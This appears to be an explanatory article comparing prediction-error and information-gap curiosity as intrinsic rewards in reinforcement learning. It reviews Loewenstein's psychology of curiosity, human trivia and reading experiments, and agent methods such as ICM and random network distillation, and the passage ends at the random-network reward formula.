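# Information-Gap and Prediction-Error Curiosity in Reinforcement Learning

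## What are the two kinds of curiosity, and why give one to a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, curiosity is a reward that the program gives itself for encountering or finding out something new, in addition to any reward from the task. Researchers add it because many tasks give rewards so rarely that a program can go a very long time without any hint of what works. There are two main ideas of what this extra reward should be for. Prediction-error curiosity rewards surprise, the difference between what the program predicted and what then happened. Information-gap curiosity draws on the psychology of human curiosity and starts from a specific question that a person knows they can't answer.

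### Learning when rewards are rare

The learning program is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state, such as the positions of a robot and the things around it. The agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. In the usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for acting is its policy, which gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about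 a third as much as an immediate one.

A reinforcement learning agent learns only from the data its own actions produce. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) traces the trade-off between exploration and exploitation to this fact. An agent that stays in the part of the environment it knows will make poor decisions, since something better may lie elsewhere, but if it keeps exploring, it gives up reward it could have had immediately.

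The simplest way to explore is to act at random occasionally. Commonly, the agent takes the best action it knows most of the time and a random one with some small probability. Researchers call such methods undirected because they don't use what the agent has learned about its own ignorance. They work well enough when rewards are frequent but fail when rewards are sparse. Suppose a reward comes only after ten correct moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time. An agent that moves at random succeeds in about one attempt in a million, or one in a trillion if the sequence is twenty moves long. All the other attempts score zero, so the agent can't tell which of them came close.

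The standard example of sparse rewards is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains that the agent receives a reward only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) rates such environments as almost impossible for undirected exploration. A designer can sometimes help by adding small rewards, such as for getting closer to a goal, but someone has to work these out for each task. Good ones are hard to find for navigation, where the direct line to the goal may run into a wall. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists hard exploration with sparse rewards as an open challenge.

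### A second reward

The remedy at issue here is to let the agent generate part of its reward itself. The reward that the task pays is the extrinsic reward. The reward that the agent computes for itself, for surprise or for learning or for some other sign of novelty, is the intrinsic reward. At every step the agent receives the sum

total reward = extrinsic reward + η × intrinsic reward,

where η (the Greek letter eta) is a weight that the designer sets. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total of this sum. Nothing else about the learning procedure has to change, which explains much of the method's appeal. An agent that has never scored a point in its task still gets feedback at every step, and as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains, this continuous feedback is what makes progress possible when the task itself offers next to none.

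The weight η is hard to set. At η = 0 the agent goes back to exploring at random, and at a very high η it explores and neglects the task. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods use a hand-tuned constant, and that a bad choice can leave the agent worse off than with the extrinsic reward alone. Adding an intrinsic reward also changes the problem the agent is solving from the one its designer posed. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an intrinsic reward which persists may pull the agent's final policy away from the best one for the task. They also offer a more favourable interpretation, in which the agent earns as much extrinsic reward as it can while doing at least a certain amount of exploring. Under this interpretation, η controls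 how strongly the agent is held to that minimum, and the designer may lower it as training goes on.

Intrinsic rewards can also be based on things other than surprise and learning. Some methods count how often the agent has been in each state and give larger rewards for less familiar ones. Others reward varied behaviour or control over what happens next. These rewards don't always help. In small grid worlds, *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* found that one well-known method, which rewards an agent for acquiring a range of distinguishable skills, did not promote exploration at all, partly because telling behaviours apart is a different aim from visiting every state evenly.

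### Measuring what an agent does not know

To compare the two kinds of curiosity one needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, which for a set of possibilities with probabilities p is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. Four equally likely answers have 2 bits, and it takes two well-chosen yes-or-no questions to settle which one is right. Lopsided odds give less than even odds, and a certainty has zero.

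Information gain is how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about some unknown, measured as the entropy before the observation minus the entropy after it. A single unexpected observation can leave the agent less certain than before, making the gain negative. But the average gain over everything the agent might observe is never negative.

The unknown in this definition need not be the observation itself. For example, an agent might have two coins, one that it knows is fair and a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. The agent doesn't know which, and both are equally likely. The next toss of either coin has 1 bit of entropy, so the agent is equally bad at predicting both. But it learns everything about the trick coin from one toss (an information gain of 1 bit), while it learns nothing new from a thousand tosses of the fair coin. The uncertainty about the trick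 coin is reducible, or epistemic, because more data would remove it. The uncertainty about the fair coin is irreducible, or aleatoric, because it comes from randomness in the world that no data can remove. In general, the entropy of the next observation is the sum of the expected information gain about how the world works and the randomness that would remain even for an agent that knew the world perfectly. Caron and colleagues warn that rewards for prediction error can easily conflate the two, and the agent may then keep returning to states that it already understands.

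### Surprise, and the gap

The idea of curiosity as prediction error goes back to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), though his 2010 review dates it to 1990. The agent has a world model, a component that learns to predict what it will observe next, and it earns an intrinsic reward whenever the prediction and the observation disagree. It therefore seeks out situations that its model predicts badly. As the model improves with practice, the errors and the reward shrink, and the agent moves on to something it still predicts poorly. Schmidhuber called this boredom. The agent doesn't need to represent a question, what it is ignorant of, or even that it is ignorant, because the error appears only after the observation arrives. In a companion paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*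 (1991), Schmidhuber defined curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". This is slightly different, because a predictor can keep making errors without ever improving. The same paper therefore proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. The rate at which prediction error falls is now called learning progress, and *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) still treats prediction error, information gain and learning progress as the range from which to pick representative curiosity methods.

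The economist George Loewenstein proposed the information-gap account of human curiosity in *The psychology of curiosity* (1994). He interpreted curiosity as a kind of deprivation that sets in when a person perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. The information gap is the difference between what someone knows about a definite question and what they want to know, and the reference point is the level of knowledge at which the gap counts as closed. A learning agent with this kind of curiosity needs an explicit question, a set of possible answers with a probability for each, and a standard for when the question is settled, none of which a surprise-driven agent requires. If only certainty will settle the question, the size of the gap is the entropy of the probability distribution over the answers. The agent is then driven by an answer it doesn't yet have, rather than by a prediction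 error it has already made, and its curiosity about the question stops when the gap closes.

Information gain is the obvious reward for this second kind of curiosity, but an agent can seek it without having an information gap in Loewenstein's sense. The agent can collect information about every feature of its environment at once, with no particular question to answer and no point at which it knows enough. Its reward is still better behaved than one based on prediction error.

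The two traditions overlap despite their different origins. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) presents Loewenstein's theory as a development of the work of Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who tied curiosity to measurable features of a stimulus, such as its novelty, complexity and how far it departs from expectation. That last feature is close to prediction error. The paper's framework for curious machines takes its measures from Berlyne and uses the gap theory to explain when curiosity arises and how strongly. On this account, a learner is indifferent to a very small gap and discouraged by a very large one.

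The two kinds of curiosity can lead agents to opposite choices. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection immediately tells it whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display off. Play keeps the display running, with random digits and colours that follow a rule the agent already knows, but withholds the answer. The paper proves that an agent that maximizes its reward for surprising observations always chooses play, for every discount factor between 0 and 1. An agent that wants to know whether the alarm will ring would choose inspection, because silence so far never rules out a later alarm.

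### Three things that "bounded" can mean

Calling information-gap curiosity "bounded" is not enough to show that it is safer than a drive with no stopping point. The word can describe quite different things, and an argument that switches between them proves nothing.

As the agent learns, the intrinsic reward for each step can shrink towards zero, so that the agent's behaviour eventually depends on the extrinsic reward. Caron and colleagues prove that a class of rewards based on information gain converges to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how its environment behaves. This fading addresses the concern that the intrinsic reward will distort the final policy.

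It can mean that the total reward for exploring is finite, however long the agent goes on. If the total is finite and no single reward is negative, the rewards must fade. But rewards can fade while their total grows without limit, which leaves no cap on what exploring can be worth to the agent. For example, one of the rewards that Viteri and colleagues try out on the alarm machine is 1/√n for the n-th sighting of an observation. The first sighting gives 1 and the ten-thousandth gives 0.01, yet the first ten thousand sightings together give nearly 200, and the first million nearly 2,000. By contrast, a reward that halves every time, 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never adds up to more than 2.

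Or it can mean that the harm from any single act is limited. Neither a fading reward nor a finite total reward guarantees this, since an agent may wreck a laboratory while collecting the last tiny reward it will ever get from curiosity. The harm depends on which actions the agent can take and whether any of them leads into a trap, a state from which it cannot recover, such as its own destruction. Amin and colleagues mention that purely random exploration also raises safety issues, because the agent may select the same unsafe action repeatedly, and they single out robotics as a field where this matters.

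### A robot with three things to try

In a small numerical example, a robot stands in front of a screen, a closed box and a lever, and at each step it can attend to one of them.

At each step, the screen shows black or white with equal probability, independently of earlier steps. The robot knows this, so it has nothing left to learn about the screen, even though it can never predict the next colour.

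The box holds one of four objects, and the robot assigns each a probability of 1/4, so its uncertainty about the contents is 2 bits. Opening the box is harmless and reveals the object.

Pulling the lever has a 0.1 probability of destroying the robot and otherwise does nothing. Someone set the wiring beforehand, so the uncertainty is reducible, and a single pull removes it. This uncertainty is 0.469 bits, less than a quarter of the information available from the box. If the lever is live, the robot registers the result just before it is destroyed, so even a fatal pull closes the information gap.

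## What does information-gap theory say, and do people behave as it predicts?

People are curious about very little of what they don't know. Loewenstein wanted to know which situations make someone curious, a question he thought earlier psychologists had neglected. They had also failed to explain why people seek out curiosity, as they do when they open a detective novel. A theory should explain why curiosity can be intense but passes quickly, why it makes people impulsive, and why the answer often disappoints them.

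### A gap that someone notices

Loewenstein's theory differs from a plain measure of ignorance because it includes a reference point, which is what the person wants to know. Economists treat income similarly when they say a salary feels low or high depending on what the person expected to earn. Suppose two people both know that the hottest planet in the solar system is either Mercury or Venus. One is writing a quiz and needs the name. The other only wanted to know whether the hottest planet is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, and both candidates are. The two people know the same amount, but only the quiz writer has an information gap.

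A gap makes someone curious only if they notice it, and noticing it takes some knowledge of the subject. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (Frede, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) describes ten experiments by the psychologist Janet Metcalfe and colleagues that illustrate this. Participants answered general knowledge questions, said how confident they were, and in some conditions learned whether they were right. Those who had been confident and then learned they were wrong became much more curious about the correct answer, because they now noticed a gap that had been there all along. When participants learned they were right, their curiosity disappeared.

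The deprivation Loewenstein had in mind is rather like hunger, unpleasant until the answer ends it. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) point out in *Curiosity and Reward* that the theory also predicts more curiosity when people expect the available information to settle the question. A sealed envelope with the answer inside should arouse more curiosity than a long book that might mention it.

### From conflict to attention

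Loewenstein's theory builds on an earlier one by Berlyne, who thought that curiosity comes from conflict. In Berlyne's view, a stimulus arouses several responses at once, such as different guesses at an answer or different expectations about who will win a match, and these get in each other's way. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, write the theory as

curiosity ∝ average strength of the competing responses × their entropy,

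where the probability of each response in the entropy is its relative strength. Someone who has barely heard of the planets has only weak responses to the question about the hottest one. Their entropy is high, but there is little force behind the conflict. An astronomer has one strong response and no conflict at all. Curiosity is greatest in between, in someone torn between two strong candidates.

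Loewenstein kept entropy as the measure of the gap. In *Information gaps* (2018), he and Russell Golman gave the theory a formal version in which attention takes the place of response strength. They assume that people get utility (the economist's measure of how well off someone is by their own lights) directly from their beliefs, whether or not the beliefs help them decide anything. For a single question, a compact way to write this is

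utility = w × (v − H).

H is the entropy of the person's beliefs about the answer. The valence v is how pleasant the possible answers are to think about, on average, weighted by their probabilities. The attention weight w depends on how important the question is to the person, how salient the situation makes it, and how much of a surprise the person has just had about it. Uncertainty therefore lowers utility, and lowers it more when the person is thinking about the question.

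Curiosity is then the utility the person expects to gain from the answer. If all the possible answers are equally neutral, v is zero, and learning the answer raises utility from −w × H to zero, a gain of w × H. Ten and colleagues arrive at the same product, but note that this is their own interpretation and that Golman and Loewenstein didn't explicitly formulate curiosity this way.

Suppose a quizmaster asks which planet is the hottest and offers Mercury, Venus, Mars and Jupiter. The contestant has no idea and is hardly listening. A hint then rules out Mars and Jupiter, and the surprise draws the contestant's attention to the question. Next the contestant half remembers a lesson about Venus's thick atmosphere, and finally the quizmaster gives the answer. The attention weights in this table are invented.

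| What the contestant believes | Entropy H (bits) | Attention w | Curiosity w × H |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally likely | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Mercury or Venus, equally likely | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Venus 90%, Mercury 10% | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Certainly Venus | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The contestant's curiosity rises and then falls as they learn more, a pattern psychologists call an inverted U. The rise comes entirely from the attention weight, w. If w were constant, the contestant would be most curious when they knew nothing, because entropy is highest then. So the theory predicts an inverted U only if we also assume that attention grows quickly enough with knowledge. The theory is also hard to refute unless experimenters measure attention separately, because otherwise they could choose weights to fit almost any curve.

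The valence term explains why people sometimes prefer not to know. Suppose a medical test has an even chance of a harmless result, with a valence of 0, and a bad one, with a valence of −4. The entropy is 1 bit. If the patient gives the matter little thought, with w at 0.5, utility is 0.5 × (−2 − 1) = −1.5. Reading the result would raise w to 1, and the average utility afterwards would be half of 0 plus half of −4, or −2, so the patient is better off not reading it. If w stayed at 0.5, the average would be −1, and the patient would be better off reading it. Frede and colleagues mention a real case: many people choose not to learn their HIV status even when finding out is free.

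### Curiosity at middling confidence

The best-known evidence for the inverted U comes from *The wick in the candle of learning* (2009), by Min Jeong Kang and colleagues, including Loewenstein. They showed participants 40 trivia questions, such as which musical instrument was meant to sound like a human singing (the violin). Participants rated how confident they were that they knew each answer and how curious they were about it. Curiosity was highest when participants were moderately confident, and low when they felt sure of the answer or had no idea. Participants were also more willing to spend time or tokens to get answers they were more curious about.

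Several groups have since replicated this result. Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, analysed ratings of the same 40 questions from 220 people recruited online. They split the participants into two groups for a later part of the experiment, and both groups showed an inverted U. However, the fit had a correlation of only 0.2, so confidence accounted for about 4% of the variation in curiosity. The inverted U is a real average tendency, but something else, perhaps the subject of the question, must explain most of why a person is more curious about one trivia question than another.

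Asking people how confident they are may also make them notice what they don't know. Frede and colleagues therefore controlled what participants learned about their own gaps. In two experiments, with 501 and 511 participants, people took a multiple-choice test on elephant conservation in Botswana, with three questions on each of six subtopics. They then chose whether to read or skip each of six chapters that contained the answers. Before each choice, half the participants saw a bar showing their knowledge of the subtopic as 0, 33, 67 or 100%, while the others saw only the title.

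Among participants who didn't see the bar, the choice to read the chapter was unrelated to how much they already knew, even though they had just taken a test on it. Among those who saw the bar, the choice did depend on their knowledge. At 33% knowledge, their odds of reading were about three times those of participants without the bar in the first experiment, and about eight times in the second, where everyone knew that they would take the test again. At 100% knowledge, their odds were less than a quarter of those of participants without the bar in both experiments.

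The effect of the full bar is good evidence for a reference point. Three correct answers can't cover everything in a chapter about elephants, but once participants learned that their knowledge was at 100%, they mostly lost interest in the rest. Another explanation, less favorable to the theory, is that they took the bar as a hint from the experimenters that reading would be a waste of time.

The experiments gave weaker support for the inverted U. In the first, participants who saw a bar at 0% were about as likely to read as those who saw 33%, and reading declined as knowledge increased. Only the second experiment had a peak at 33%. Both results depend on the very few participants who ever saw a bar at 0%, 30 in the first experiment and 22 in the second. Guessing also makes the scores less accurate. With four options per question, someone who knows nothing about a subtopic has a 42% chance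 of getting all three questions wrong and the same chance of getting exactly one right. The main analyses exclude participants who read every chapter or none, more than half the total, though Frede and colleagues report that the full data reproduce the main findings.

In the second experiment, the bar also helped people learn. At 33% prior knowledge, the group that saw it improved by about half a point (out of three) more than the group that didn't.

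### How large should the gap be?

Researchers who agree on the inverted U can still disagree about where it peaks. Dubey and Griffiths give Loewenstein's formula as −c log c, where c is the person's confidence. This peaks at a confidence of 37%. The uncertainty term they fitted to the ratings, following Kang and colleagues, is c(1 − c), which peaks at 50%. Dubey and Griffiths' own theory puts the peak at 63%. None of the experiments measured curiosity finely enough to choose between these, and scoring 33% on a subtopic is also different from being 33% sure of one answer.

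In Metcalfe's own theory, curiosity grows more and more steeply as a person feels closer to the answer, then drops to zero when they retrieve it. Her best example is having a name on the tip of one's tongue. The urge to find out is particularly strong then, but the person isn't torn between rival answers, so Berlyne's theory has trouble explaining it. Ten and colleagues conclude that conflict may be sufficient but not necessary for curiosity. The example is also hard to explain using entropy, because calculating entropy requires a list of possible answers, and someone with a name on the tip of their tongue can't produce even one.

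The size of the gap also can't fully explain curiosity. Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025), in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, point out that if noticing a gap were enough, nobody could put down an encyclopedia. They propose that people first make a quick, automatic appraisal of each gap's relevance, novelty and pleasantness. People also judge whether they could cope with the answer. Someone who suspects a spouse of having an affair may want to know the truth when they could leave or repair the marriage, but may avoid it when they could do neither. In Golman and Loewenstein's terms, such appraisals help determine w and v. The proposal helps explain why one gap gets attention and another doesn't, which the theory had left open. But with so many kinds of appraisal to draw on, it too needs predictions made in advance, and Erdemli and colleagues leave the testing to future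 work.

### Is curiosity unpleasant?

Loewenstein holds that an unanswered question causes discomfort, which people want to end. Other researchers think curiosity is the anticipation of information as a reward. People wait for answers, spend tokens on them and even accept electric shocks to get them, but this behaviour doesn't show which view is right, because they might be trying either to end a discomfort or to gain a pleasure.

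Brain imaging has produced support for both sides. Erdemli and colleagues cite an experiment in which blurred pictures made people curious and activated regions associated with conflict and arousal, while seeing the clear picture activated regions associated with reward. Kang and colleagues found that high curiosity about trivia questions went with activity in a region that responds to rewards. The two experiments aroused curiosity in different ways, so their results don't contradict each other. Both results are only indirect evidence about how curiosity feels.

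Marvin and Shohamy tested the reward account more directly. They gave 81 people 69 trivia questions. For each question, participants could say they knew the answer, skip the question, or wait 10 to 30 seconds to see the answer. Afterwards, participants rated how curious they had been about each question and how satisfied they were with the answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Marvin and Shohamy call satisfaction minus curiosity the information prediction error. It compares how much the person valued the answer with how much they had expected to value it, which a learning agent's prediction error does not do.

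As expected, participants were more likely to wait when they were more curious. They were also more willing to wait for answers to pleasant questions than to neutral ones, and no less willing to wait for answers to unpleasant questions than to neutral ones. About a week later, 66 of them took a memory test. They remembered an answer better if they had been curious about it, and better still if it had been more satisfying than they expected.

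This fits the idea that people learn from information as they learn from money or food, by comparing what they get with what they expected. But participants rated their curiosity after the main task, when they had already seen the answers they waited for, so the answers may have influenced the ratings. The data also can't show that people respond to the difference between satisfaction and curiosity, because a model that includes curiosity and that difference makes the same predictions as one that includes curiosity and satisfaction separately. People may simply remember satisfying answers.

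*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) reports a result that favours Loewenstein. People usually value a reward less when it takes more effort to get, so if curiosity is the anticipation of a reward, it should fall as the effort rises. Liquin tested this in three experiments with 419 participants. In one, 82 students rated their curiosity about trivia questions, knowing they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see the answer. Average curiosity was 3.53 out of 7 when the answer took 15 presses and 3.56 when it took 60. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 133 times more probable if effort had no effect on curiosity than if it had one.

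When participants in later experiments could choose whether to do the work at all, they were less willing to pursue answers that took more effort, but just as curious about them. However, the extra work in the students' experiment took only about eight seconds, and participants may reasonably ignore effort when asked how curious they are about an answer.

The psychologist Jordan Litman distinguishes curiosity as interest, in which people enjoy approaching something uncertain, from curiosity as deprivation, in which they want to get rid of the uncertainty. Ten and colleagues describe a study in which Litman and his colleagues measured both as personality traits and then asked trivia questions. People who scored high on interest were more curious about answers they simply didn't know, while those who scored high on deprivation were more curious about answers on the tip of their tongue. If Litman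 is right, Loewenstein's theory describes the second kind well but leaves much of the first unexplained, including the pleasure of starting a subject one knows nothing about.

### Curiosity as a guide to what is worth learning

Dubey and Griffiths begin with what curiosity is for. They suppose that a person will meet various things in future and does better by responding to them correctly. The value of the person's knowledge is

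V = Σ p × c,

where p is the probability that a given thing will come up and c is the person's confidence of responding correctly to it. Confidence grows with the number of past exposures, h, according to c = 1 − e^(−h). Curiosity about something is the rate at which another exposure would raise V, which works out as p × e^(−h).

If everything is equally likely to come up, p is constant and the person should be most curious about whatever is least familiar. Often, though, the things a person has met most are also the most likely to come up again. Then p grows in proportion to h, and curiosity is proportional to h × e^(−h), which rises until one exposure and then falls. On this theory, whether novelty or a middling gap is the best trigger depends on the environment.

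Dubey and Griffiths tested this on the 220 people who had already rated the trivia questions. Before a quiz on ten of the questions, which paid 8 cents per correct answer, participants could reveal any of the answers by waiting ten seconds for each. One group knew that the quiz was more likely to include questions they had felt confident about, and they mostly revealed answers they were moderately confident about. The other group knew every question was equally likely to appear, and they mostly revealed the answers they were least confident about.

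The experiment shows that people adapt their search for information to what will be useful. It is less clear whether their curiosity adapts, because the quiz paid them for knowing the answers, and some researchers, such as Erdemli and colleagues, count only the wish for knowledge that serves no other goal as curiosity. The earlier ratings, which carried no payment, had followed an inverted U in both groups. Frede and colleagues also tested the theory in their second experiment by announcing that participants would take another test. They expected this to make people more eager to read about subjects on which they had scored zero. They detected no such effect, but so few people had scored zero that the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

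Ten and colleagues compare seven theories of the inverted U, including those of Berlyne, Loewenstein, Metcalfe, and Dubey and Griffiths. Three of the theories start from the problem of how to divide limited time among many things to learn. Ten and colleagues find that these three give essentially the same solution, which is to follow learning progress by studying whatever is increasing one's knowledge fastest.

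Whether this policy produces an inverted U depends on the shape of the learning curve. If each hour of practice helps less than the one before, and every subject is equally important, a learner should always choose the newest subject. If progress is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near mastery, the learner should choose subjects they half know. Here Ten and colleagues correct Dubey and Griffiths, who had claimed that their predictions hold for any curve on which confidence increases with exposure. Ten and colleagues regard the inverted U as a by-product of pursuing knowledge and don't expect to find it everywhere. That would help to explain the mixed results on elephant conservation. They also speculate that people who follow an information gap learn at close to the best rate, but their review contains no new experiment.

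Following a gap and following progress lead to different choices when a question stays uncertain no matter how much someone studies it. A person who preferred middling confidence for its own sake could keep guessing at the robot's random screen forever, whereas someone who followed progress would give up. There is some evidence that people follow progress. Liquin cites several supporting studies, including *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), by Alexandr Ten and colleagues.

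Progress is hard to measure, however, because a learner has to compare their current performance with their earlier performance. Over a short interval the comparison is mostly noise, and over a long one the learner may waste a lot of time before finding out that they aren't improving. They also have no past performance to compare for something they have never tried, unless they extrapolate from similar things. An information gap doesn't have this problem, because a person can recognise that they don't know an answer before trying to find it.

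## How does prediction error drive an agent to explore?

Prediction error is much easier to measure than learning progress, because the agent needs only its latest prediction and the observation that followed.

### From error to exploration

An agent with this kind of curiosity has two parts that learn, the policy and a predictor. Each step goes as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action.
2. From the current observation and the action, the predictor predicts the next observation.
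3. The agent acts and observes what actually happens.
4. The agent computes the distance between prediction and observation and counts it as intrinsic reward.
5. Training adjusts the predictor so that its error will be smaller next time, and adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

The policy and the predictor work against each other, because the policy learns to visit places where the prediction error is high, and each visit lets the predictor reduce that error. Suppose there are two rooms, one with a lamp of brightness 8 and the other with a lamp of brightness 6. The predictor starts at 0 for both, and each visit moves its prediction for that room halfway to the true value. If the reward is the squared error, the first three visits give rewards of 64, 16 and 4 in the first room and 36, 9 and 2.25 in the second. After one visit to each, the first room offers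 the larger reward (16 against 9), but one more visit there leaves the second room ahead (9 against 4). An agent that kept up with these changes would alternate between the rooms until the reward in both was negligible, and then look elsewhere.

Real agents track these changing rewards less closely. The policy learns from past rewards, and by the time it has learned that a room gives a reward of 64, the room no longer does. The agent also can't receive a reward for a place before visiting it, so it first goes there by chance or because the place resembles others that gave high rewards. After that, because the policy maximizes the sum of future rewards, the agent will cross a long stretch of familiar ground, where it receives no reward, to get back to a place where its predictions still fail.

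### A controller and a world model

Schmidhuber's design of 1991 has a controller, which chooses the actions, and a world model. According to Schmidhuber's companion paper of the same year, the world model also had an output that predicted the size of its own error. The controller learned to choose actions that would make this output large. If x is an observation and x̂ the model's prediction of it, a typical choice for the reward is

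intrinsic reward = ½ ‖x(t+1) − x̂(t+1)‖²,

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences over all the numbers that make up the observation. The agent thus had a rough forecast of where it would be wrong.

This formula counts every number in the observation toward the error, which is reasonable for a few sensor readings but not for a camera image with thousands of pixels, most of them irrelevant. There is also little evidence for this first design. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, a review of two decades of his own work, Schmidhuber (2010) credited only the later variants, which no longer rewarded the raw error, with experiments in which intrinsic rewards sped up learning of a task.

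### Leaving out what doesn't concern the agent

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, adapted the idea to agents that learn from images. They imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict the position of every leaf, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted a reward that responds to what the agent controls and to what can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else, but not to the leaves.

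Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns an image s into a shorter list of numbers φ(s), called its features. In the experiments, the encoder reduced four small grey frames, 7,056 pixels in all, to 288 numbers. A second network, the inverse model, takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training improves the encoder and the inverse model together. The encoder therefore keeps whatever helps to identify the action, and has no reason to keep the leaves. Finally, a forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error is the reward:

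intrinsic reward = ½ ‖φ̂(s(t+1)) − φ(s(t+1))‖².

The inverse model also prevents the encoder from giving every image the same features. This could happen if the encoder were trained only to reduce the forward model's error, and it would make both the error and the reward zero everywhere.

However, this training doesn't guarantee that the features include the other driver's car. Even if the car is about to hit the agent, seeing it may not help to work out which way the agent just steered.

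Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a nine-room maze from VizDoom, a research version of the video game *Doom*. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise, and each attempt ended after 2,100 steps. In the two harder versions, the agent started 270 or 350 steps from the vest by the shortest route. An agent with a standard learning algorithm (A3C) and no curiosity failed in both. With ICM added, it learned to find the vest every time from the nearer start and in 66% of training runs from the farther one, presumably two out of three, since they ran each method three times. A version that predicted pixels instead of features succeeded from the nearer start but never from the farther one.

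Two further tests help show why ICM worked. When white noise replaced 40% of the image, the full version still got a perfect score from the nearer start, while the pixel version did much worse. When random numbers replaced the curiosity reward, no agent reached the vest, so the benefit didn't come merely from having an extra reward.

ICM also scored higher than VIME, a method that rewards information gain about how the environment works. From the nearer start, ICM averaged 100% and VIME 46%. This is weak evidence that prediction error is the better reward, because the VIME agent used a different learning algorithm and its score came from another group's experiments.

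In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent received no reward from the game, but it still learned to get through more than 30% of the first level and to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that dying limits the agent to the part of the game it has already seen, where its predictions are good and its curiosity reward is low. A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped the agent, because jumping over it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

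What the agent learned on the first level partly carried over to others. Without more training, it covered an average distance of 319 on the third level, compared with 12 for an agent trained only on that level. But when it trained further on the third level, with curiosity as its only reward, its average fell to 98. It had reached an obstacle it couldn't pass, and everything before the obstacle was already familiar, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy deteriorated.

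### Agents with no other reward

Two games are too few to show whether curiosity alone generally teaches an agent anything useful. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried it in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari video games. The reward was the surprisal of the next observation's features,

intrinsic reward = −log p(φ(x(t+1)) | x(t), a(t)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to those features, given the current observation x(t) and the action a(t). With base-2 logarithms, an outcome to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. In practice they used the squared error, which amounts to the same thing, up to constants, if the model assumes that outcomes scatter around its prediction in a bell curve of fixed width.

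The researchers removed the signal that tells an agent the game is over, because that signal can reveal the goal. In *Breakout*, where the player loses a life by missing the ball, an agent can score well by trying to make the game last. Without the signal, losing only returned the agent to the opening screen, which it could predict well and so earned little reward for reaching.

Burda and colleagues compared several kinds of features. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Curious agents using features learned through an inverse model, as in ICM, outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games. Those using features from a randomly initialized network that was never trained did so in 70%. Random features have the advantage of staying fixed while the forward model learns to predict them. Learned features seemed to transfer better to new levels of *Super Mario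 Bros.*, but Burda and colleagues noted that they may omit important things the agent can't immediately affect, such as another driver's car.

A curiosity-driven agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels without ever seeing a score. When curiosity drove both players in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

Still, outscoring a random agent is a weak test, and some curious agents failed it, for example in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. The choice of environments also favours curiosity. Game designers lead players towards new things and award points along the way, so an agent that looks for novelty will often collect points by accident. In *Breakout*, each brick that disappears makes the pattern more complicated and adds to the score. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how curious agents would perform in environments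 that nobody designed to be interesting.

The study also ran a smaller test in which curiosity was added to a task's own reward. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the end, agents without curiosity never found the goal in any trial, while agents with it usually learned to reach the goal every time. A curiosity bonus also improved scores in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards, though the study describes those experiments as preliminary.

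### Predicting a random network

Random features had worked surprisingly well as a description of what the agent sees. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, went further and dropped the prediction of the future altogether. Their method uses two networks that both receive the observation x. The target network f has random values that never change. The predictor f̂ trains to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent collects, and the reward is its remaining error on the observation the agent has just reached:

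intrinsic reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

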